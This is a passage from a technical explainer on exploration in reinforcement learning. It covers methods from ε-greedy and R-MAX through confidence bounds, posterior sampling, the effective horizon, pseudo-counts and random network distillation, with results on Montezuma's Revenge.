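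A more careful agent could write down every failed sequence and never repeat one. This would only halve the average number of episodes, to about 524,000, because each failure rules out just one of about a million codes. In some environments no algorithm can do much better, as Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. In their worst case, exactly one sequence of actions brings a reward, and the agent may have to try about half of all sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one.

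The lock is easier because the agent can see its position and recognise the dead state, so a wrong press at position 1 rules out half of all codes. To use this information, the agent keeps a separate record for each button at each position. It assumes that any button it hasn't tried might lead to a reward, and uses its records of the buttons it has tried to plan a route to an untried one.

The agent has 42 combinations of state and button to test, two for each of the 20 positions and two for the dead state. The open lock adds none, because the press that opens it ends the episode. Since the lock involves no chance, an episode that uses only combinations the agent has already tried goes exactly as planned. The agent would choose such an episode only if it ended in the reward, so every failed episode must test at least one new combination. One of the 42 opens the lock, so the agent opens it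 by the 42nd episode at the latest, within 840 presses, or 14 minutes.

Most agents of this kind finish sooner. Only 20 of the buttons are wrong, so an agent that knows the dead state is useless fails at most 20 times. If it also sticks to buttons that have worked and tests new ones only at the furthest position it has reached, it guesses wrong at about half the positions and fails 10 times on average. An agent that always heads for the nearest untried button goes back to test the wrong buttons at early positions, even after finding the right ones, and fails about 20 times. Koenig (1998), in *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for agents trying to reach a goal in an unknown environment. He showed that always moving to the closest unvisited state is not optimal in the worst case, although researchers had believed it was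 a good rule.

### Why a little randomness is not enough

Many practical agents mix random and deliberate choices. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε, such as 0.1. (This ε has nothing to do with the tolerance ε in the definition of sample complexity.)

In the lock, all the estimates are zero until the agent gets its first reward, so the greedy choice is arbitrary. If the agent breaks ties at random, it needs a million episodes. If it breaks ties by pressing left, it presses right only 5 per cent of the time when ε is 0.1. For a code with ten lefts and ten rights, it would then need about 17 trillion episodes on average. If the code is random, no value of ε gives a better average than pressing at random. The *softmax* rule, which makes an action more likely the higher its estimated value, doesn't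 help either, because equal estimates give equal probabilities.

When a basic Q-learning agent first succeeds, it raises the value of only the last button press. It then has to reach position 20 by chance again before it learns that the correct button at position 19 is worth pressing, and so on back to the start. These waits add up to roughly another million episodes. An agent that stores its past steps and learns from them repeatedly can avoid these waits, but it still has to wait for the first success.

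An ε-greedy agent occasionally tries a single random action. Kearns and Singh propose an agent that would instead, with the same small probability, carry out a whole plan for reaching an unfamiliar state. To test a button at position 15, an agent first needs 14 correct presses in a row. A plan can produce them reliably, but isolated random presses almost never will.

Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* shows that in some environments with $S$ states and $A$ actions, ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of $A^S$ exploratory steps, with probability at least one half. His example is the easier type of lock, where a wrong press sends the agent back to the first position. With 20 positions, random pressing opens that lock after 2,097,150 presses on average. This is a tenth of the 21 million above because the agent doesn't have to finish a failed episode before trying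 again. The number still doubles with each added position.

The first analyses of this problem date from the early 1990s. Whitehead (1991) studied a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero and which gets a reward only at a goal. He proved that the agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. Among the actions that change its distance from the goal, let $P_+$ be the share that lead away and $P_-$ the share that lead closer. If $P_+$ is larger, the expected time to first reach the goal grows like $(P_+/P_-)^k$, where $k$ is the greatest possible distance from the goal. With $k=100$, this factor is about 55 if 51 per cent of these actions lead away, and about 500 million if 55 per cent do.

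Whitehead's proof covers only deterministic environments in which every action can be undone and the proportions are the same almost everywhere. But he expected many interesting tasks to have more wrong actions than right ones. A robot that fits engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to make progress.

He concluded that learners need help from other agents. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler remedy, a small change to how the task is represented or how learning starts. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), they describe the change as either a penalty for each action or different initial values. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each action and all estimates start at zero. The actions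 it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so a purely greedy agent seeks out untried actions without any randomness.

Sebastian Thrun distinguished directed from undirected exploration in a 1992 survey. According to *Efficient Exploration*, a set of Technion course notes, undirected methods such as ε-greedy and softmax consider only the agent's current state. Directed methods use more information, such as visit counts that lead the agent to the least visited state. Thrun and Moller objected that random actions waste time in regions the agent already knows well, and that a child exploring this way would burn itself repeatedly.

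### E³: known states and unknown states

Kearns and Singh's E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit) algorithm divides the environment's states into those the agent knows well and the rest.

1. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there and records the result. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
2. Once the agent has tried every action in a state often enough for accurate estimates, it marks the state as known.
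3. On arriving in a known state, it builds a model of the known states, with one extra state that stands for everything else.
4. It computes two plans in this model. One collects as much reward as possible without leaving the known states, and the other has the best chance of reaching the extra state within a fixed number of steps.
5. If the first plan is close to the best return possible anywhere, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the second.

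At least one of the plans must be good. Suppose the best policy earns an average of 0.8 per step over the next 100 steps, but the agent can earn only 0.7 if it stays in known states. The other 0.1 must come from runs that enter unknown states. No run can earn more than 1 per step on average, so at least 10 per cent of the best policy's runs must leave the known states. The exploration plan is at least as likely to leave them, so it needs at most ten attempts on average. Kearns and Singh call this the Explore or Exploit Lemma.

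Exploration in E³ also has to end. If a state becomes known after $m$ visits and there are $S$ states, the agent can spend at most $Sm$ steps in balanced wandering before it knows them all. It may stop much earlier, because it only has to learn about the states that a near-optimal policy needs.

Step 5 requires the agent to know the best possible return. An agent without this information can compute its chance of reaching an unknown state and explore whenever that chance is high enough. This agent explores everything it can reach in reasonable time before it starts collecting rewards. Kearns and Singh suggest that a practical version should exploit more often and run an exploration plan only occasionally, with a probability that falls over time.

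For 1,000 states, plans of 100 steps and a tolerated loss of 0.1 per step, the proof requires the agent to try each action about $10^{24}$ times in every state, leaving out constants and logarithms. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to reduce this figure. They wanted to prove that the number of visits needed grows polynomially rather than exponentially, and they expected implementations to need far fewer.

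### R-MAX: one plan that does both jobs

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-MAX, the agent computes only one plan, assuming that any action it has tried fewer than $m$ times leads to the largest possible reward at every step from then on. The version below is for episodes of $H$ steps.

```
Given: the states, the actions, the episode length H,
       the largest possible reward Rmax, and a number of trials m

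for every state s and action a:
    count(s, a) = 0

for each episode:

    # Build an optimistic model
    for every state s and action a:
        if count(s, a) >= m:
            use the average reward and the frequencies
            of next states observed so far
        else:
            assume that a pays Rmax and leads to an
            imaginary state that pays Rmax at every step

    # Plan
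    find the best policy in this model,
    working backwards from step H

    # Act
    for each of the H steps:
        take the action that the policy gives for state s
        record the reward and the next state
        add 1 to count(s, a)
```

In the lock, one trial of each button is enough, so $m=1$. At first all buttons have the same estimated value. Suppose the agent presses left at position 1, enters the dead state and presses left there for the rest of the episode. It has now recorded the results of both presses. In the next episode, the estimated value of pressing right at position 1 is still 20 points, 1 per step, while going back to the dead state to try its right button is valued at only 19. The agent therefore presses right and moves on to position 2. R-MAX tries nearby untried buttons first because reaching the imaginary state earlier is worth more, so it tests nearly every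 wrong button and fails about 20 times.

If the outcomes depend on chance, $m$ has to be much larger. The threshold is also crude, because the agent treats an action as completely unknown after $m-1$ trials and as completely known after one more.

### Confidence bounds

Later methods replace the threshold with a bonus that shrinks gradually. After $n$ trials of an action, the estimate of its value is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the agent adds a bonus of about that size to the estimate and picks the action with the highest total.

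Suppose the delivery robot has reached its destination by lift on 80 of 100 rounds and by a loading ramp on 2 of 4. Each route's score is its success rate plus a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n is the number of rounds on which the robot has tried it. The lift scores $0.8+0.1=0.9$ and the ramp scores $0.5+0.5=1.0$, so the robot tries the ramp again. If the ramp has worked on 15 of 25 rounds by the time the robot next compares them, its score is $0.6+0.2=0.8$, and the robot returns to the lift because the longer record makes it much less likely that the ramp is better.

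In a task with many steps, the agent also has to plan a route to places where the bonuses are large. UCBVI, an algorithm by Azar, Osband and Munos, does this by including the bonus in the Bellman equation. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\ \hat R(s,a)+b(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

where $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the estimates from the agent's records, $b(s,a)$ is the bonus, and $V(s')$ is the highest $Q$ in the next state. In its simplest form the bonus is proportional to $H/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, because a wrong estimate of the next state can change the total reward by up to $H$. A large bonus at position 15 of the lock therefore raises the value of the correct buttons at positions 1 to 14, and the agent goes there deliberately.

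UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm for uninterrupted interaction, starts with every environment that is consistent with its records, within a margin of error. It looks for the one in which some policy earns the highest average reward, then follows that policy. It changes policy only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. If it changed more often, it might repeatedly head for distant states and turn back before reaching them.

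An agent can also be optimistic without building a model. Q-learning with bonuses starts every estimate at the largest possible total, $H$. After each step the agent updates the estimate for the action it took:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r+V(s')+b(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ and the bonus both fall as the number of trials rises. Zhang and colleagues put the memory requirement of this approach at about $SAH$ numbers, compared with up to $S^2AH$ for a full model. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that means about a million numbers instead of up to a billion.

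Delayed Q-learning, an earlier method of this kind, also keeps optimistic values and updates them cautiously. Langford reports that it needs a number of exploratory steps proportional to $SA$, whereas E³ needs $S^2A$. However, that number grows faster than E³'s as the required accuracy or the length of the task increases, so Delayed Q-learning isn't always better.

### Why optimism works

An agent that underestimates an action may never take it and so never discover its mistake. If a robot believes that a new corridor ends at a locked door, it will stay on its old route even if the corridor is a shortcut. If it wrongly believes that the corridor is a shortcut, it will go in and find the locked door. Acting on an optimistic error therefore gives the agent the evidence it needs to correct it.

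To turn this into a proof, let $\tilde V$ be the value that the agent's optimistic model assigns to its chosen policy $\pi$. If the bonuses are large enough to cover the errors in the estimates, then $\tilde V$ is at least as large as the true optimal value $V^*$. The optimal policy was among the candidates, its optimistic value was at least $V^*$, and the agent picked the candidate with the highest optimistic value. The expected loss in the episode therefore satisfies

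$$V^*-V^\pi\le\tilde V-V^\pi$$

The right-hand side compares the same policy in the model and in reality. The two values can differ only if the policy takes actions whose effects the agent has misjudged. If the difference is small, the agent has lost little by following the optimistic plan. If it is large, the agent is likely to take actions it knows little about, and each such step improves its estimates. There are only $SA$ state-action pairs, and the agent can badly misjudge each one only a limited number of times.

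Adding up the bonuses gives the square-root law for regret. The loss in an episode is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the way, because the estimate may be too high by one bonus before the agent adds another. Let $T=KH$ be the total number of steps, $n(s,a)$ the final number of visits to each combination, and $c$ a factor that contains constants and logarithms. Then

$$\text{Regret}(K)\lesssim 2cH\sum_{s,a}\sum_{i=1}^{n(s,a)}\frac{1}{\sqrt i}\ \le\ 4cH\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{n(s,a)}\ \le\ 4cH\sqrt{SAT}$$

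The second step holds because $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n$ is at most $2\sqrt n$. The sum is 18.6 for 100 visits and 198.5 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits make it only about ten times as large. The last step holds because the total of the square roots is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over all $SA$ combinations.

If the rules may differ at each step of an episode, there are $SAH$ combinations to learn about, and the same sum gives regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^4K}$. This is $\sqrt H$ times the lower bound. The sharper version of UCBVI removes the extra factor by making the bonus smaller where the value of the next state varies little. This works because the total reward in an episode can't exceed $H$, so the outcome can't be highly uncertain at every step.

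The simple bonus covers the error in $\hat P$ only if the values $V(s')$ don't depend on the data used to estimate $\hat P$, but the agent computes them from the same data. UCRL2 avoids this problem by allowing for errors in all the transition probabilities at once, but this introduces another factor of $\sqrt S$. Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in period by finding a new way to separate the transition estimates from the value estimates in the proof.

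### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. The agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it learns. At the start of each episode, it draws one environment according to the current probabilities, computes the best policy for that environment, and follows that policy for the whole episode.

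Suppose the agent knows the lock's general design but considers all $2^{20}$ codes equally likely. It draws a code at random and enters it. If the first wrong press is at position 3, it has learned the correct buttons for positions 1 to 3, and the next code it draws will agree with them. Each time it reaches a new position, it has a one-half chance of guessing correctly, so it fails 10 times on average across the 20 positions. Unlike R-MAX, this agent knows from the start that every position has one correct button and that the dead state is useless.

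An ε-greedy agent makes new random choices at every step, so it rarely stays on one unfamiliar course for long. A posterior-sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior each episode and acts consistently with that draw. The draw is not always optimistic, but if the prior is correct, the true environment has the same distribution as the draw, so the best values in the two environments are equal on average. In the proof, this equality replaces the inequality $\tilde V\ge V^*$.

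The method also avoids UCRL2's search through all plausible environments, because the agent plans in only one. But the method needs a reasonable prior. If the prior gives the true environment a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it.

### Random exploration often succeeds

Most successful deep reinforcement learning relies on random exploration, even though these results suggest that nobody should. DQN and PPO, two of the most widely used algorithms, have both learned to play many video games without directed exploration. DQN normally explores with ε-greedy, and PPO samples actions from its own gradually changing policy. DQN stores its past steps and learns from them repeatedly, but it doesn't use them to seek out actions it hasn't tried.

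Liu and Brunskill (2018) gave bounds for Q-learning with random exploration that depend on the structure of the environment. One relevant quantity is the *covering length*, the number of episodes a random agent needs for an even chance of trying every action in every state. In the lock, it is at least about a million episodes, because the agent has to reach position 20 and try both buttons there.

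Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different explanation and tested it against others. They assembled 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen games and 33 from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The environments had 3 to 18 actions and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state and transition in each one, so the researchers could calculate the optimal policy and the theoretical bounds exactly. They then ran PPO and DQN for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117.

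"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" examined 155 environments. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the highest average reward if every later action in the episode were random. PPO succeeded in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The *effective horizon* generalises this. It comes from an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. For the first step of the task, GORP tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions, runs $m$ episodes for each with random actions after the sequence, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward. It then does the same for the second step, and so on. With $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, this takes $H^2A^km$ steps in total. If $m$ is the smallest number that gives at least an even chance of finding the optimal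 policy, the effective horizon is

$$E=k+\log_A m$$

for the value of $k$ that makes $E$ smallest. The total is then $H^2A^E$, so the cost is exponential in $E$ rather than in the full length of the episode.

In the lock, the correct first press followed by random presses leads to the reward once in 524,288 attempts, and the wrong press never does. GORP needs hundreds of thousands of episodes to detect the difference, so the effective horizon is about 20, which is about the full length of the lock. If every correct press earned 1 point, a few random episodes would reveal the better button. The effective horizon would fall to about 5, ignoring smaller terms, and would stay there even if the agent received all its points at the end of the episode.

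Many games are closer to this second lock. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$ steps. But the game's effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both PPO and DQN solved it in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The table shows how well five bounds predicted the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed in the environments they solved. A correlation of 1 would mean that a bound ranked the environments perfectly by difficulty. The typical error is the median factor by which a bound was too high or too low.

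| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Rewards within a fixed number of steps | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Directed exploration (states × actions × episode length) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

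The effective horizon ranked the environments best, although the formula for directed exploration gave closer estimates of the number of steps needed. The effective horizon alone was also enough to predict with 86 per cent accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed within five million steps. Laidlaw and colleagues then added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid tasks and tried to predict how much faster learning would become, with weaker results. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the bound based on rewards within a fixed number of steps did better, with a correlation of 0.70.

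In a deterministic environment, GORP can return to any state by repeating the same actions, but randomness prevents this. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the 155 environments random by adding a 25 per cent chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. They also replaced GORP's averages with a neural network that estimates values for states it hasn't seen before, creating an algorithm called SQIRL. PPO solved 96 of the environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, so they present it as a way to understand the other algorithms, not as a replacement.

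These experiments explain why random exploration works on many benchmarks, but an agent without a model can't use the effective horizon to decide how to explore, because calculating it requires a complete table of the environment. After half a million failures, an agent that presses at random can't tell whether it is facing a 20-step lock or an environment with no reward. The directed agent can tell once it has tested all 42 combinations, because it has then seen the whole environment.

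This advantage depends on having few enough states to test. Suppose instead that every sequence of presses leads to a different state and every correct press earns 1 point. A 20-step task then has about a million states, and R-MAX could run more than two million tests on combinations that don't matter. GORP would need about 16,000 steps, again leaving out smaller terms, because it can find the best policy without visiting every state.

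### The assumption behind optimism

Optimistic exploration requires an agent that can survive a bad trial and continue from a useful state, because the agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it. If R-MAX needs 100 trials before it counts an action as known, the agent may touch a hot stove 100 times, and the damage could disable it before it has enough data to stop.

Episodic resets guarantee this kind of survival, and so does a finite diameter. Without either, even the guarantee for E³ becomes much weaker. Kearns and Singh extend their theorem in two ways to environments where the long-run average reward depends on the starting state. One compares the agent's reward with what a policy would earn from its worst starting state. The other requires only that the agent reach a state for which it has a near-optimal policy. In the lock without resets, an agent stuck in the dead state meets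 both standards, because no policy can earn anything there. A directed agent can open this lock only by guessing all 20 buttons correctly the first time, and its chance of doing so is one in 1,048,576, the same as for an agent pressing at random.

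## Exploration when the world is too large to count

A directed agent opens the 20-step lock quickly because it can keep a separate record for each of the 42 combinations of state and button. Suppose it now sees the lock through a camera, and flickering light and sensor noise ensure that no two pictures of the same position are identical. If the agent treats each picture as a state, it has never tried either button in the state it is in. R-MAX then gives both buttons the same optimistic value at every step, so the agent chooses between them arbitrarily. Even with perfect records, it does no better than an agent that presses at random, and needs about a million episodes to open the lock.

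Most interesting environments have too many states to count visits to each one. Games for the Atari 2600 console are the usual test for exploration methods. The console's screen has 210 × 160 pixels, each with 128 possible colours, so the number of possible screens has about 71,000 digits. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that with so many states the visit count of the current state is almost always zero, and that count-based methods had played no part in the successes of deep reinforcement learning until then.

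To use its experience, the agent needs a way to judge which states are alike. If it distinguishes states too finely, every state will always seem new. Too coarse a judgement leaves it with nothing new to try, as happens after two presses to an agent that counts all pictures of the lock as one state. For the lock, the right judgement ignores the grain and keeps the position, but nobody tells the agent this. All the methods below involve such a judgement, though it is often implicit in a neural network.

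### Counting similar states together

The simplest substitute for a visit count converts each state into a short code and counts the codes. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits this method to Tang and co-authors, who tested both simple and learned codes. A code might record only the average brightness of each patch in a coarse grid, which cancels out most of the grain. But if the grid is too coarse, positions 7 and 8 may get the same code, and the agent then gets no bonus when it first reaches position 8.

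Bellemare and colleagues left the judgement to a *density model*, a statistical model that assigns a probability to each picture based on the pictures so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the current picture, and let $\rho'$ be its probability after the model has trained on that picture once more. If the model were a table of counts in which the picture had appeared $\hat N$ times out of $\hat n$, these would be

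$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}$$

Solving the two equations gives the *pseudo-count*:

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

The pseudo-count depends on how much one more viewing of a picture changes the probability the model gives it. Suppose that probability is 0.02. If another viewing raises it to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196, which implies that the model has already been trained on many similar pictures. The agent receives a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N+0.01}$ on top of the game's reward, where $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a new picture, 0.035 for a pseudo-count of 2 and 0.0036 for a pseudo-count of 196.

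They tested the formula on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so no two arrivals at the top of the screen look the same. The pseudo-count for an arrival was almost zero the first time and then rose roughly in line with the true count. But it was only a fraction of the true count, and the ratio between two pseudo-counts did not match the ratio between the true counts. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times.

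Under this formula, training the density model on a picture must never lower that picture's probability. The model's learning rate must also fall to about $1/n$ after $n$ pictures for pseudo-counts to be comparable with true counts. Bellemare and colleagues had used a much simpler model than a neural network, on shrunken grey images. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) used a neural network to examine whether a better density model leads to better exploration.

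They also acknowledged that they had not explained where the judgement of likeness comes from. The choice of density model implicitly determines that judgement, and a model that predicts pixels well may be sensitive to details irrelevant to the task. Martin and co-authors therefore computed the pseudo-count from features of the state instead of the raw picture, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes.

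The square root in the bonus matters because, as Kolter and Ng showed, no bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues later proved that *information gain*, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs, is at most $1/\hat N$. After 100 visits it has fallen to 0.01 or less, while $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is still 0.1. An agent that used immediate information gain as its bonus would therefore explore too little.

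### Prediction error and the noisy television

A second family of methods avoids counting. The agent trains a neural network to predict what it will see next and receives the prediction error as a bonus:

$$i_t=\big\|\hat f(s_t,a_t)-g(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here $g$ turns the next observation into a list of numbers, and $\hat f$ is the prediction of that list. Networks make larger errors on inputs unlike those they have trained on, so the bonus is high in unfamiliar places and falls as those places become familiar. Two states count as alike if learning about one improves the prediction for the other.

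The prediction error can also be high for reasons unrelated to novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of error: too little training data, randomness in the outcome, a network that lacks necessary information or is too simple, and a training process that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a useful guide to where to explore. The second causes the *noisy television* problem. Nobody can predict the next frame of static on an untuned television, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching it indefinitely.

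Suppose the dead state in the lock contains such a television. A wrong press at position 1 then leads to 19 more steps of static, each earning a bonus that never shrinks. The correct buttons lead through 20 positions that soon stop being surprising, so the agent learns to press the wrong button as early as possible.

Burda and colleagues saw the same failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about collecting treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. In their version, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent on the boundary between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next, and learned to move back and forth there. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO with no bonus.

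One solution is to reward a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself. Static is as unpredictable after a thousand hours as after one, so it yields no reward. But the agent has to measure how much each experience improves its network, and Burda and colleagues say such methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale up.

Another remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and co-authors, has the agent predict learned features of its next observation. A network learns these features by inferring which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. Representing things the agent can't affect doesn't help with this task, so the features tend to leave out the static. The remedy fails if the agent can change the channel, because the picture then depends on its actions.

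### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues chose a prediction problem without any chance in it. Their method, *random network distillation* (RND), uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing. The second trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list. The remaining difference is the bonus:

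$$i_t=\big\|\hat f(s_{t+1})-f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The target $f$ always gives the same output for the same picture, and the second network can in principle match it, which removes the second and third sources of error. A perfect match on every possible input would make the bonus useless, because the agent would find nothing new. In a test with handwritten digits, the second network trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not generalise too far.

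RND does not fully solve the television problem. A frame of static is a picture the second network hasn't trained on, and the bonus disappears only if the network learns to match the target on static in general. RND did avoid the problem at the boundary between two rooms, where the outcome was unpredictable but always one of two familiar pictures.

An episode in these games ends when the agent loses its last life, and the usual sum of future rewards stops there. Burda and colleagues let the sum of bonuses continue into the next game, arguing that a discovery is just as new after a restart. When agents received only the bonus, this version explored the most, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The sum of score rewards still had to stop at the end of each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

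The bonus also attracted agents to danger. Once an agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and few of the agent's past experiences contain them. In a game the agent loses a life, but a physical machine with the same bonus might seek out the edge of a staircase.

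### Ensembles and episodic memory

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn the same prediction task. Their predictions differ more where data are scarce, so the agent can use the disagreement as an exploration bonus. With enough static to learn from, every network predicts the same average grey, and the bonus disappears even though the predictions are still wrong.

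An ensemble can also stand in for posterior sampling. Osband and co-authors train several value estimates, pick one at random at the start of each episode and follow it until the episode ends, much as the agent in the lock example draws one code and enters it. Burda and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, RND's error estimates how much an ensemble would disagree if all its members were learning to output zero. RND gets this estimate by training one network instead of a whole ensemble.

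These bonuses shrink over the agent's lifetime. After a thousand trips through the first room, the agent no longer gets a bonus for crossing it, even if the unexplored rooms lie beyond. *Episodic memory* adds a bonus that resets at the start of each episode. The agent stores a compressed version of each state it has visited in the current episode, and its bonus depends on how far its present state is from the stored ones. The agent therefore gets a bonus for crossing the first room in every episode, but never for standing still or walking in circles. Measuring distance again requires judging how alike two states are, which these systems usually learn to do. If the agent's interaction isn't divided into episodes, its designer would have to decide when it should forget stored states.

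### The record on Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, *Montezuma's Revenge* was the main test of these methods. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN, which reached human level in many Atari games in 2015, scored zero in this one.

The table gives mean scores for agents that learned without demonstrations. Burda and colleagues put the average human score at 4,753. The last column converts the experience into playing time at the console's 60 frames a second.

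| Method | Year | Mean score | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 | 200 million | 39 days |
| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,700 (best run 6,600) | 100 million for the best run | 19 days |
| RND, 128 games in parallel | 2018 | 8,152 | 2 billion | 1 year |
| RND, 1,024 games in parallel | 2018 | 10,070 | 16 billion | 8 years |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 | Nearly 80 billion | 42 years |

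Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used pseudo-counts, reliably passed through 15 of the 24 rooms after 50 million frames. RND agents often found 22 rooms, and one run visited all 24 and scored 17,500. Agent57, from DeepMind, combined episodic memory with RND and learned a range of policies, from highly exploratory to purely reward-seeking, along with a rule for choosing among them. It was the first program to pass the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard set. It needed 80 billion frames for the slowest game, which was not *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2022, Kapturowski and co-authors, also at DeepMind, reduced the requirement for all 57 games to 390 million frames, or 75 days of play.

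One puzzle in the game shows a limit of novelty bonuses. The first level has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door but disappears when used. To finish, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of taking the immediate reward for opening nearer ones. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to make this worthwhile, so their agents solved the puzzle only occasionally and by accident. They concluded that RND can handle the consequences of short-term decisions but cannot coordinate decisions over a long period.

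Progress on a single game may also be weak evidence of progress in exploration generally. Taïga and co-authors tested this in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020) by adding several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, to the same learning algorithm. The bonuses raised scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the other hard games they gave no meaningful advantage over ε-greedy exploration, and in easy games the methods that did best in *Montezuma's Revenge* often did worse than ε-greedy. Increasing the training from 200 million frames to a billion did not change these findings. Taïga and co-authors suggest that changes to the networks and learning algorithms may explain much of the apparent progress.

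The original papers are somewhat more favourable. In Burda and colleagues' tests on six hard games, RND clearly beat PPO in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Venture* (1,859 against 0) and *Private Eye* (8,666 against 105). The two were close in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and in *Pitfall!* neither found any reward. Bellemare and colleagues tested another algorithm, A3C, on 60 games. With pseudo-counts, the number of games in which it failed to do much better than random play fell from 15 to 10. Taïga and co-authors' comparison is a stricter test of the bonuses because it uses the same learning algorithm with all of them.

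### Futures, frontiers and second tries

Researchers have recently looked for a better signal than the novelty of the current image. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) measure similarity by time. They train a network to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states elsewhere in the agent's records. The network learns to place a state and its likely futures close together. The bonus is the distance between the present state and action and a state that came later, so it is highest where the future is hardest to predict. Static drawn from the same distribution at every step doesn't help the network recognise what follows what, so training does not encourage the network to represent it. They report that adding noise made no difference to their agent in a noisy-television test.

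With no reward except this bonus, a simulated humanoid learned to escape from a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which none of the rival methods discovered. Mohamed and colleagues also compared their method with a 2025 method by Jiang and co-authors that keeps an episodic memory and rewards the agent for being many steps away from everything in it. Mohamed's method covered more ground in the humanoid maze and did much better in Crafter, a survival game. Jiang's did better when a robot arm had to move a cube between bins, and the two were about equal in a maze for a four-legged robot. Most of these agents received exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, and Mohamed and colleagues leave extending the method to images for future work.

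Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, return to the idea behind E³, that an agent should travel deliberately to the edge of what it knows. At the start of each episode, their agent picks a target on this frontier, goes there, and explores towards the main goal. To decide what lies on the frontier, it scores its familiarity with the whole route:

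$$F=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{N(s_i)}{N(s_i)+1}$$

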